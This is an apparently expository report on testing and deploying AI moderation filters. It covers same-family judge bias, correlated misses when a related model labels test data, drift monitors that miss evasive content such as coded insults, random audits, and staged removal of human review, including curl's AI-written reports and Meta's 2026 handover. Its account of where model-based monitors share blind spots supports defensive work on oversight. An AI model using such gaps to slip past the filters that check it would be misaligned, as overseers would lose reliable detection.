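Awuni and colleagues measured how much judges favor their own model family by keeping the answers fixed and comparing the judges. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 7.6 percentage points more than the other judges did, and the Yi judge favored Yi's answers by the same margin. The average across the four families was 6.7 points. A simpler measure compares how often a judge chooses its own family's answers with how often it chooses the others', but this mixes bias with answer quality. It gave the Qwen judge a bias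 of 16 points and the Yi judge almost none, when the judges as a whole rated Qwen's answers better and Yi's worse.

The effect remained when the researchers controlled for human judgements of the same answers. Familiar wording may explain part of it. The judges gave each word fragment in same-family text about twice the probability they gave fragments in other text, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. It is uncertain whether the result applies to filters, because the judges chose the better of two answers, while a filter decides whether one item breaks a rule.

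Two other studies come closer to measuring misses. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company as an answer key for the others. Each of these judges gave weaker models credit for wrong answers that matched its own, and sometimes scored models from its own company especially generously. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark the written answers of 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65.

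A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of such questions, the Llama model was more accurate, answering 51% correctly compared with the small Qwen model's 41%. The small Qwen model's 71% probably includes many wrong answers that the judge accepted, but the total can't show how many, because the judge may also have rejected right answers.

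Tests of self-correction don't settle whether a filter can be trusted with content from a similar model. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserted the same mistake either into a model's own unfinished reply or into a message from the user. Across 14 models, success at correcting the mistake was 64.5% lower on average when it was in the model's own reply. A filter doesn't have this particular handicap, because it reads every submission as text from outside.

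Tsui also collected real mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected. When these mistakes were presented as outside text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A filter built on the same model that wrote the content might do equally badly. But the mistakes may have been hard for any model to catch, and the experiment doesn't show how many an unrelated model would have caught.

None of these studies compared a filter's misses on its own family's content with its misses on equally difficult content from other families. The claim is plausible, but an organisation shouldn't quantify it without testing its own filter.

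### When a related model supplies the labels

Shared mistakes do the most damage when they also affect the test. If a model related to the filter labels the test sample, it may overlook the same target items as the filter, and the test then counts those misses as correct decisions.

Suppose the filter misses 200 of 1,000 target items, so its true recall is 80%. The labelling model misses 150 of the same 1,000 items and makes no other mistakes, so the test contains 850 labelled targets. If the filter also missed 120 of those 150, the test counts only 80 of its 200 misses. Measured recall is then 770 / 850, or 91%.

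| Misses in common | Correlation between misses | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 80% |
| 66 | 0.25 | 84% |
| 120 | 0.63 | 91% |
| 150 | 0.84 | 94% |

If the labelling model's errors are independent of the filter's, it overlooks the same proportion of the targets the filter missed as of those the filter flagged, so measured recall stays at the true 80%. But measured precision is too low, because the labels turn 120 correct flags into apparent false positives.

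Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare one imperfect test with another. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which the reference test finds only half of all infections. A new test that really finds 80% of infections appears to find 80% if its errors are independent of the reference test's, but 96% if the two tests' errors among infected people have a correlation of 0.4. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* warns that testers often can't assume independence, especially when the classifier and the reference depend on the same process.

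An extreme case comes from research on search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took search systems from a shared competition and re-ranked their results with Umbrela, a tool that uses a language model to judge whether a document is relevant. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, twelve of the re-ranked systems scored above 0.95 when Umbrela also supplied the relevance labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 when humans supplied them.

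Using the model for re-ranking was fine, because it improved the systems by human standards. The mistake was using it again to score them. The same mistake can be less visible with a filter, for example when a company trains it on one model's labels and later has that model label the test set. The statistical corrections described earlier can't fix this, because they treat the labels as correct.

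### A grid of sources and filters

An organisation can find out whether its filter has a family problem by crossing several sources of content with several filters:

1. The tester writes a set of briefs, such as a message that promises impossible investment returns, together with briefs for harmless near-misses.
2. People and models from several families each write an item for every brief. Some models will refuse some requests, so the tester keeps only the briefs that every source completed.
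3. Human reviewers label the items without knowing who or what wrote them.
4. Every filter screens every item, also without information about the source.
5. The tester works out the miss rate and the false positive rate for each combination of source and filter.

The tester includes human-written items to check whether the filters treat human writing worse than model writing, as the screeners did in the résumé study. For streams whose targets contain mistakes, the tester should collect mistakes the models really made, because a model may easily recognise a mistake it inserted on request.

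Suppose the grid gives these miss rates for two families, A and B.

| Source of the target items | Filter A misses | Filter B misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 12% | 18% |
| Model B | 6% | 16% |

Filter A misses twice as many of its own family's items as of the other family's, a difference of six percentage points. But filter B also misses more of model A's items than of model B's, by two points. Subtracting two from six leaves four points that neither the difficulty of the items nor the general strength of the filters explains. These four points combine the family effects of both filters, so the tester would need more families to tell which filter is responsible.

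Awuni and colleagues could compare judges directly because every judge in their experiment gave the same total amount of support, but filters have no such constraint. A direct comparison on model A's items would make filter A appear to have no family problem, because it misses fewer of those items than filter B does.

Detecting a four-point effect takes a large test. With 500 target items from each source and a correlation of 0.4 between the filters' misses, the 95% margin of error is about 4.6 points. Reducing it to two points takes about 2,600 target items per source. The tester can generate that many, but people have to label them, and near-copies add less information than distinct items.

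The same results show how often each pair of filters misses the same items, which an operator needs to know before adding a second filter. The grid can't measure recall on the live stream because its items are not a random sample of that stream.

### Choosing a second opinion

Using another developer's model is the easiest response to shared mistakes, but it makes more sense to choose a pair of models by measuring how often both miss the same errors. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs differed far more, with joint error rates from 0.5% to 29%.

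A signal that doesn't come from a language model can be more independent. Software can run the code in a bug report, and a platform can look at an account's age or at the payments behind an advertisement. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, tested the value of such checks by inserting errors into recent papers and asking AI reviewers to find them. On 15 astrophysics papers, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79% of the numerical errors and 55% of the mathematical errors by reading alone. When it worked as an agent that could run code, it found 91% and 71%. These differences are imprecise because the papers contained only about 45 errors of each type.

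A reviewer that always retrieved and read the cited papers found 47% of the false citations in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 27%. It had no such lead on machine learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature. Outside checks help most where the model lacks the information, but many moderation rules have no outside fact to check.

Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors that needs no labels. The tester shows two models a claim and its opposite, such as "this input can overflow the buffer" and "this input cannot overflow the buffer". If both models accept both statements, they share at least one error, so the rate at which this happens is a minimum for their joint error rate. A low rate doesn't show that shared errors are rare, because two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true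 one don't contradict themselves.

Random samples labeled by people remain the main safeguard because they can reveal misses that every model shares. But people may not be fully independent of the models, since models learn from what people write. Spiro found that human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT varied across topics much as the models' errors did, although the comparison covered only five topics.

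A good argument against putting independence first is that a strong filter from the writing model's own family may catch more errors than a weak filter from another. Suppose again that the writing model is wrong about 10% of its claims, and that the correlations are Gorbett and colleagues' averages of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them.

| Filter | Claims it gets wrong | Writer's mistakes that it passes |
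|---|---|---|
| Same family | 10% | 42% |
| Different family | 10% | 33% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 29% |

At equal accuracy, the unrelated filter is better. Halving the related filter's error rate more than makes up for the difference, but if the correlation between its errors and the writer's rose above about 0.43, the less accurate unrelated filter would catch more. That could happen, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes.

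Zubeldia and colleagues' results include a real case of a related reviewer doing better than an unrelated one. A Claude model had inserted the errors in the astrophysics papers. With the same detailed instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 53% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro, an unrelated model, found 37%. GPT-5.5, also unrelated, found 61%. Capability seems to have mattered more than family here, but Claude inserted these errors on purpose, so they may differ from the ones it makes by accident.

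The argument is much weaker for a model that supplies test labels. In the example with 1,000 targets, an independent labelling model that misses 150 gives the correct recall of 80%. A related one that misses only 60 gives 85% if the filter misses the same 60, because the test doesn't count those 60 as filter misses.

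## How accuracy changes after the test

A random sample of the stream shows how often a filter was wrong in the weeks the sample came from. After that, its accuracy can drift even if nobody changes the filter.

### Five kinds of drift

Prevalence can change. For example, AI-written papers apparently became much more common at NeurIPS within a year. If nothing else has changed, an organisation that knows the new prevalence can recalculate the filter's precision without a new test.

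A change in what the items look like is harder to correct for because it alters the filter's error rates. Spammers may adopt new wording, and harmless items change too. A citation checker may mistake a real paper for an invented one just because the paper was published after the checker was trained.

A filter can become less accurate when the rule it applies changes, even if the items stay the same. Stenberg describes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* how the maintainers of curl, a data transfer program, were raising the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability in autumn 2026. A filter trained on their earlier decisions would be wrong about reports it used to get right. Kath and colleagues note that older classifiers need new human labels in such cases, while a language model can take the new policy as input. Its error rates under the new policy still need measuring.

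If an organisation rents its filter through an online interface, the filter's behaviour may change while the model name stays the same. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models recognise invented references. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of the 513 genuine references in one test set in May 2026 and 15.4% in September, a rise from about 37 wrong flags to 79. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 12.7% to 16.1% over the same period. The researchers accessed both models through an intermediary service, so the service may have caused the changes, rather than the models.

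Human reviewers' accuracy also drifts, sometimes within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In a set of labelled images, the paper also identifies nine annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, though all nine had passed the attention checks. These nine were chosen because their accuracy fell, so they don't show how common such declines are. Reviewer drift still matters after the filter takes over, because reviewers supply the labels used to check it.

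A fixed set of items with settled labels helps identify the last two kinds of drift. If the filter's results on the same items change from one week to the next, something has changed in the model or the software around it. The organisation can slip some of these items into the reviewers' queue to see whether the reviewers have changed. But the set can't reveal new kinds of item, because it doesn't contain any.

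### Curl's vulnerability reports

The security reports sent to curl changed almost completely in less than a year. The project had paid people who found security holes in it since 2019. In July 2025, its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of that year's reports were "AI slop", worthless reports written with a language model. Only about 5% of all the year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. The project received roughly two reports a week, and each one occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours.

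The slop got worse. In the slides for a talk on 1 February 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg estimated that slop made up 30–70% of submissions, though he said the exact rate was hard to assess. One report described a function that didn't exist and a crash that didn't happen. The project ended its payments on the day of the talk.

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that slop was no longer a problem by April. Reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025, and 15–16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports had involved AI. Ending the payments may have deterred careless reporters, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because people from more than two dozen other projects told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend. Better AI tools seem the likelier cause.

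Curl's maintainers assessed these reports themselves. Suppose they had instead trained a filter on the 2025 reports to reject slop, making slop the target item. Slop was easiest to recognise by its style. Stenberg's slides list excessive politeness, perfect English, many bullet points and great length. Suppose the filter flags 90% of reports in this style and 5% of all others. For simplicity, assume that only slop had this style in 2025 and that every report had it in spring 2026.

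| Per 100 reports | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slop | 20 | almost none |
| Genuine vulnerabilities | 5 | 15 |
| Reports the filter rejects | 22 | 90 |
| Slop it rejects | 18 | almost none |
| Genuine vulnerabilities it rejects | 0.25 | 13.5 |

In 2025, this filter has a recall of 90% and a precision of 82%, which looks good enough to use. A few months later, it rejects nine out of ten real vulnerabilities. Stenberg says more than one report was arriving per day by then, so the filter would discard at least four real vulnerabilities a month.

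Some of the reports that the filter wrongly rejects could describe serious flaws. Stenberg (2026) announced that curl's 14 October release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, including the first rated "high" severity since 2023. In another 2026 post, he said that AI was involved in all of the hundreds of reports from the preceding months. The report of the high-severity flaw may well have been written in the style that the filter had learned to reject.

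Testing the filter on the 2025 reports would have given little warning. Reports arrived at two a week in the first half of that year, for a total of just over 50, and about three were genuine vulnerabilities. Even if the filter had passed all three, its true rejection rate for genuine vulnerabilities could still have been as high as 63%.

A filter that checked the content of reports would have stayed useful for longer. Software can check whether a function exists and whether a crash occurs, and recent reports often include code that reproduces the problem. But such a filter would now remove few reports. In his October 2026 slides, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg describes the reports as technically correct but often wrong about security.

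In November, OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that searches open-source code for security holes, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one was completely wrong. A filter that rejected only the unfounded reports would have removed four and left the maintainers with 41. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of this batch, up from about 43% of vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the increase may come from the stricter rule, since the maintainers now class some findings as bugs that they would once have called vulnerabilities.

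### How fast accuracy decays

Drift can also be gradual. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, trained a classifier on three months of questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, to predict which questions would attract many views. They then tested it on each of the following 52 weeks.

They measured its performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen popular question a higher score than a randomly chosen unpopular one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. Because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, a fall in AUC means the classifier has become worse at telling the two groups apart, which moving the threshold can't fix.

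Over the year, the classifier's AUC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so by the end of the year the patterns the classifier had learned made its predictions worse than chance. If the scores of popular and other questions follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 10%, the classifier finds 39% of the popular questions at an AUC of 0.76 but only 7% at 0.45.

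Fono and colleagues also retrained a copy every 13 weeks on all the data collected so far. Its AUC rose to around 0.80 at each retraining but was mostly between 0.65 and 0.70. Quarterly retraining therefore prevented the collapse, but much of each gain disappeared before the next retraining. Retraining more often might have helped. That is easy when the labels are view counts, which are free, but a moderation filter needs people to label the new items.

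A moderation filter may also decay more slowly than this, because popularity is unusually changeable. In 2025, for instance, some of the most viewed questions were about new AI tools. The 52-week curve is a reason for an organisation to measure its own filter's decay, but it doesn't show how often to retrain filters for other tasks.

Language models that follow written instructions don't depend on old labels in the same way, but their knowledge still ends with their training data. Kim and colleagues tested their citation checkers on 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 75.9% of them, compared with 41.1% of the mostly older references in the main test. Eight of the twelve models, including GPT-5.1, wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 88.7% of the newer references. The models with older training data tended to flag any paper they didn't know.

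If a conference kept using GPT-5.1, the model's false positive rate would rise as more of the cited papers were newer than its training data. The rate would be about 45% if a tenth of the genuine references were newer, and about 58% if half were.

Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 had the most recent training data of any model except a control, and their rates hardly changed between older and newer references in the May run. They may be better at recognising what they don't know, or they may have seen these papers in training, in which case the problem is only postponed. Kim and colleagues also tried reminding models of the date their training data ended. This reduced the wrong flags on recent papers, but mostly because the models declined to decide, which leaves the decision to a person. Database lookups don't always help either, because databases can be slow to add recent papers.

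### Monitors that need no labels

Human labels take time, so some monitors look for drift without them by comparing the latest items with a reference batch from around the time of the test. They can compare the wording of the two batches or the filter's output on them, such as its average score, the share of items it flags, or how often it is uncertain.

In the curl example, the share of rejected reports rises from 22% to 90%, so even a crude monitor would raise an alarm. But the maintainers would have to read some of the rejected reports to find out whether slop had become more common or good researchers had started using AI.

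Other changes barely affect these signals. In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a filter on older online comments from the public Civil Comments dataset and applied it to 6,500 comments from 2017. They compared the wording of the two batches using Jensen–Shannon distance, which here measures how much the frequencies of short letter sequences differ. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the batches share no sequences.

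| What the monitor tracked | Human labels needed | Result | Alarm threshold | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | no | 0.078 | 0.30 | no |
| Filter's uncertainty | no | +0.007 | +0.03 | no |
| Filter's average toxicity score | no | −0.001 | +0.03 | no |
| Share of comments attacking an identity group | yes | +3.3 points | +0.5 points | yes |
| Average rating for identity attacks | yes | +0.031 | +0.01 | yes |
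| Share of comments that are toxic and missed | yes | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | yes |

A seventh monitor, which tracked the share of comments the filter flagged and needed no labels, also raised no alarm. All the alarms came from monitors that used human labels.

The wording monitor can miss such a change because target items make up so little of the stream. Suppose they are 1% of it, and a fifth of their senders switch to a coded insult that the filter never catches. Only 0.2% of the stream would change. Even if the new items shared no letter sequences with the old ones, the Jensen–Shannon distance would be only about 0.03, a tenth of the alarm threshold. But if recall had been 95%, it would fall to 76%.

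With 100,000 items a day and a false positive rate of 1%, the number of items the filter flags each day would also drop from 1,940 to 1,750. An operator might notice that, but would see the same drop if a fifth of the abusive senders had left.

Missed harm rose on Civil Comments, but recall may have fallen only slightly. The share of all comments that are toxic and missed equals prevalence × (1 − recall), so it also rises when toxic comments become more common. Xin and colleagues had aimed for a recall of at least 85% on the older comments, and recall on the newer ones was 84.5%. Still, harmful comments were getting through more often, and none of the label-free monitors detected the increase.

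Those monitors did better on a larger change. Xin and colleagues applied a second filter, trained on another comment dataset, to DynaHate, a collection of hate speech and harmless text built to be hard for classifiers. Recall was only 71%. The wording distance was 0.28, still just below the threshold, but the filter's uncertainty, average score and flagged share all set off alarms. A lower wording threshold would have caught this change, but would presumably also cause more false alarms in ordinary weeks.

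Xin and colleagues then updated both filters on 800 recent items each, chosen mainly because the filters were likely to get them wrong. Recall rose to 87.8% on Civil Comments and 85.2% on DynaHate, but overall accuracy on DynaHate was still only 60%. Based on their figures, the updated DynaHate filter wrongly flagged about 71% of the harmless items, up from 63%.

### How long a random audit takes

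In a random audit, people label items drawn from the whole stream, whatever the filter decided about them. An audit can reveal any kind of drift that changes the error rates, as long as the reviewers recognise the target items. However, it takes time because it covers only a few items and must find enough misses to reveal a change, whereas a label-free monitor can process every item immediately.

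Suppose an organisation audits 1,000 items a week at a prevalence of 1%. The sample contains about ten target items. If the filter's recall is 95%, the audit finds 0.5 misses a week on average. If recall has fallen to 85%, it finds 1.5. The number found in any one period varies by chance and approximately follows a Poisson distribution:

P(exactly k misses) = e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ / k!

Here m is the expected number of misses. With m = 1.5, the chance of finding none in a given week is e⁻¹·⁵, or 22%, so finding none in one week is weak evidence that the filter is accurate.

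The organisation can add up the misses over several weeks and raise an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. The table uses the lowest threshold that a filter with 95% recall would reach at most 5% of the time.

| Weeks | Expected misses at 95% recall | Expected misses at 85% recall | Alarm level | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.4% | 19% |
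| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 1.9% | 47% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 6 | 4.2% | 76% |
| 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 9 | 4.0% | 92% |

The audit therefore takes about five weeks to detect the fall, and even then it has a one in four chance of missing it. If the stream contains 100,000 items a day, the filter lets through an extra 100 target items each day, or 3,500 over the five weeks.

The chance of detecting the fall depends on the total number of labels, so a larger weekly audit shortens the delay. An audit of 5,000 items a week would have the same chance after one week, but someone would have to pay for that many labels every week. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the audit of 1,000 items a week would need about 50 weeks, and the forum classifier went from useful to worse than guessing in that time.

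A year contains ten separate five-week periods, so a filter that hasn't changed still has about a 35% chance of setting off at least one false alarm in that time. An alarm is therefore a good reason to label a larger sample before changing the filter or switching it off.

As with discard-pile samples, reviewers' mistakes can outnumber the filter's real misses, so a second person should check every apparent miss. If reviewers wrongly label 0.1% of the harmless items as targets, they add about one false miss a week, twice the number of real misses at 95% recall. If their error rate rises because they are tired, the filter will seem to have got worse.

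### Auditing doubtful items more heavily

An audit finds misses sooner if it concentrates on items where they are likely. In the earlier example of stratified sampling, 80% of the misses were among the 5,000 items that scored just below the threshold, and the rest were among about 93,000 with lower scores. The organisation can audit 500 items from each of these two groups instead of drawing 1,000 from the whole stream.

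At 95% recall, the filter misses 50 of 1,000 target items, 40 of them in the doubtful group. The audit then finds about four misses a week instead of 0.5. At 85% recall, it finds about 12. An alarm level of nine gives about a 2% chance of a false alarm and about an 86% chance of detecting the fall within one week.

This helps little with items the filter scores very low, such as a new coded insult. If all 100 additional misses are in the low-scoring group, the expected weekly total rises only from about 4.1 to 4.6, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation.

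The organisation can still detect such a change if it counts the low-scoring group separately. Over five weeks, the 500 items a week from that group would contain about 0.27 misses before the change and about 3.0 after it. If two misses in five weeks trigger an alarm, the chance of a false alarm is about 3% and the chance of detecting the change is 79%. This method is about as fast as the simple audit. An organisation that audited only doubtful items would never find these misses.

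## Removing human review in stages

Even a filter that did well in every test can fail once it acts alone. An organisation can limit the damage by handing over decisions gradually and being able to restore human review at each step. It first runs the filter in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. It then lets the filter decide the clear cases, and later more of the doubtful ones. The organisation keeps auditing a random sample of decisions for as long as the filter is in use.

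To decide which cases are clear, the organisation needs to know what each kind of error costs.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose an item has probability p of being a target. If the filter flags it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false flag. If the filter passes it, the expected cost is p × the cost of a miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

p > cost of a false flag / (cost of a false flag + cost of a miss).

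If a platform sets the cost of wrongly removing a comment at $6 and the cost of leaving an abusive comment up at $2, the threshold is 6/(6 + 2), or 75%. In document review, a false flag might cost $2 of a lawyer's time and a miss might cost $98, which gives a threshold of 2%.

Nobody knows exactly how much harm each kind of error does, but only the ratio of the two harms affects the threshold. A wrongful removal mostly harms the author, so a platform that counts only its own losses will set the threshold too low.

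Human review adds a third option. Suppose reading a comment costs $0.50 and reviewers are always right. The filter should then act alone only when its expected error costs less than $0.50:

- It passes a comment when p × $2 is below $0.50, so when p is below 25%.
- It removes a comment when (1 − p) × $6 is below $0.50, so when p is above about 92%.

People decide everything in between. If they misjudge 10% of both abusive and legitimate comments, the range they review shrinks to about 46–88%. It disappears only if they are wrong a third of the time, or if reading a comment costs $1.50. So a filter's good average accuracy doesn't justify taking people off the doubtful comments. The platform needs to know how often reviewers are wrong about those comments.

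### Why the scores must be calibrated

These thresholds work only if the filter is calibrated, meaning its scores are real probabilities. For example, 95% of the items it scores at 95% should be targets. If only 70% of them are, the platform still removes them all, including the 30% that aren't targets, because 95% is above its 92% threshold.

| Choice for 1,000 comments scored at 95% | Cost if 95% are targets | Cost if 70% are targets |
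|---|---|---|
| Remove them all | $300 | $1,800 |
| Pass them all | $1,900 | $1,400 |
| Have people read them | $500 | $500 |

Removing human review is the most expensive choice, though it looked like the cheapest. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of when AI moderators should hand a case to people, treats well-calibrated confidence as a condition for safe automation.

To calibrate the filter, the platform groups shadow-mode items by score and has people label a random sample from each group. It then replaces each group's score with the share of sampled items that people labeled as targets. It should do this separately for each language, because items scored at 95% could be targets 98% of the time in English but only 75% of the time in Swahili.

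Calibration also depends on prevalence. If targets fall from 1% of the stream to 0.1%, a score that used to mean a 95% chance that an item is a target now means about 65%, even if the filter distinguishes targets from other items just as well.

### The four stages

The table applies the thresholds from the comment example. The organisation should fix its own numbers before it sees any results.

| Stage | What people decide | What the organisation measures | What permits the next stage | What triggers a return |
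|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Everything | Errors by the filter and the reviewers, against blind expert labels | In each major language, targets make up over 92% of every score group the filter would remove and under 25% of every group it would pass | Nothing, as the filter hasn't acted yet |
| Clear cases only | Comments between 25% and 92% | Errors in a random sample of the filter's decisions | On doubtful comments, the filter's errors cost less than review, including the reviewers' errors | Either share crosses its limit |
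| Wider automation | A random control group, and appeals | Total cost of errors and review in both groups | The filter's group costs less for a period fixed in advance | The filter's group costs more, overall or in a major language |
| Permanent random audit | The audit sample, and appeals | Recall, false positive rate and prevalence | No further stage | A confirmed alarm, a new model or a changed rule |

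In shadow mode, reviewers should not see the filter's decisions, or they may start to copy them. If experts label 300 comments that scored just above the removal threshold and find 285 targets, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion of targets is 92% to 97%, which is just enough to go ahead. The organisation can't learn from shadow mode how senders will react, because the filter's decisions don't affect them yet, so it still needs a separate test with people who try to get past the filter.

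Shadow mode also shows how much work a threshold will create. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a filter that selects news articles for a humanitarian organisation's staff to read. The developers ran a new model beside the existing system for two weeks and then tuned the threshold for each language. They estimated that, with a new source of articles, one approach would have raised the weekly reading load from 46 to 951 articles.

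In the second stage, an organisation may prefer to start by letting the filter approve items without human review, since that removes nobody's speech. Meta did something similar in 2025, using language models to take items out of the review queue when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. The errors at this stage are rule-breaking items that the filter approves. These produce few complaints, so someone has to label a random sample of the approved items.

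For the third stage, *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a limited rollout with stopping criteria fixed in advance. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests sending 5–10% of traffic to a new prompt for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back immediately if results get worse. Two days is long enough to notice a crash or many wrong removals, but too short to measure recall precisely. In the stream of 100,000 items a day, where 1% are targets, 5% of traffic contains about 100 targets in two days. Even if people read all 10,000 items and find that the filter caught 90 of the targets, its recall could be from 83% to 94%.

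Pinterest's daily measurement of rule-breaking content is a good model for the permanent audit. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest checks its AI labeller against the majority vote of three people before launch, then sends a random part of each day's sample to people. The system alerts an employee when the weekly figure moves by more than the smallest change it can reliably detect, typically 5–6.5% of the usual level. Pinterest then relabels the same items, and experts check the ones that affected the estimate most before anyone accepts the change as real. Pinterest also retests the labeller whenever the model changes.

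Pinterest measures how much forbidden content users still see after its filters have acted. That amount could rise because the filters have got worse or because people are posting more forbidden content, so an organisation that wants to know which must also estimate recall.

Some failures are too short for an audit to catch. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for a brief period, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A simple alarm on the number of removals per hour may detect such a failure long before the weekly sample does.

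### What appeals can and can't show

Appeals can't replace an audit, even though they arrive quickly and take little effort to collect. They reveal none of the filter's misses and only some of its false flags, because authors may not know they can appeal, may not write the language of the form, or may expect to lose.

| | English | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Comments removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongly removed | 500 | 1,500 |
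| Share of those authors who appeal | 40% | 8% |
| Successful appeals, if every justified appeal succeeds | 200 | 120 |

The filter's removals are wrong three times as often in Swahili as in English, but successful appeals make it look more accurate in Swahili. If people checked 400 random removals in each language instead of relying on appeals, they would find about 20 mistakes in English and 60 in Swahili.

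A change in the number of successful appeals over time is just as hard to interpret. The number falls when the filter improves, but also when the appeal form becomes harder to find or authors give up. If the filter's own model decides the appeals, it may repeat its mistakes, which would make the reversal rate misleadingly low.

User reports can reveal some misses, but they have similar gaps. Dobi and colleagues found that the prevalence of violating content was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports. A sudden rise in appeals or reports is still a useful reason to investigate, but the decision to move to the next stage can't be based on those counts.

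### What leaves with the reviewers

When reviewers stop reading the stream, the organisation loses its supply of new labels. An audit of 1,000 items a week at 1% prevalence produces only about 520 labelled targets a year for all rules and languages combined. Doubtful cases and appeals supply more labels, but a filter retrained on those alone will never learn to catch a coded insult that it scores as harmless.

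Reviewers also notice where the rules are unclear. Pinterest keeps some of this knowledge by having experts study widely seen items that its labeller flags day after day. The experts decide whether each item reflects an ambiguous policy, a new threat or a labelling mistake.

The organisation may also lose the ability to go back to full human review. Suppose a reviewer can read 500 comments a day. Reading all 100,000 takes 200 people, reading the doubtful 5% takes ten, and the weekly audit takes one person two days. An organisation that keeps only the auditor can discover that the filter has failed, but it can't review every comment itself until it has hired and trained another 199 people, which takes months.

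The organisation has to be able to return to an earlier stage. It can keep the previous version of the filter running in shadow mode, ready to take over. It can raise the removal threshold, which reduces wrongful removals but increases misses. It can also retain enough trained reviewers to handle the worst-affected language or rule while engineers repair the filter. The number of reviewers who leave at each stage should depend on how much work might come back to human review.

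### Meta's handover in 2026

Meta is carrying out one of the largest handovers of this kind. In December 2025, it announced a move to new language models "over the next few years" in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). In one test, such models had detected fake celebrity accounts better than both Meta's existing software and its human reviewers. Meta (2026) repeated the timescale in March.

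According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares each AI system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only after seeing it "consistently perform better than our current methods". Meta also promises a phased rollout and continuous monitoring. People still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

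That is a stricter standard than non-inferiority, which allows the new system to be slightly worse. But Meta doesn't say how large the tests are, how much better a system must be, or who decides which is right when the model and an experienced reviewer disagree.

Meta's early results are promising but hard to interpret. One system stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, but Meta doesn't say how many attempts got through. Another found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. User reports of celebrity impersonation fell by 80%, though users don't notice or report every case.

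The handover has apparently gone much faster than "the next few years" suggests. In June 2026, the Financial Times reported that language models had replaced about half of all human review requests. According to heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), Meta expected AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* puts the planned share for those types above 90%. The Financial Times figure covers only requests that used to go to people, so it doesn't mean people still decide half of all cases.

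Sources told the Financial Times that the main purpose was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denied this and said the reason was quality. In its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Some employees said the rollout was too fast and the company had too few measures of performance, which Meta also disputed.

Staff were more critical in November. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarises what they told the Guardian. They said the systems often removed legitimate posts and misunderstood nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. They described "skeleton teams", and one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. If that is typical, Meta has already lost some of its capacity to return to human review.

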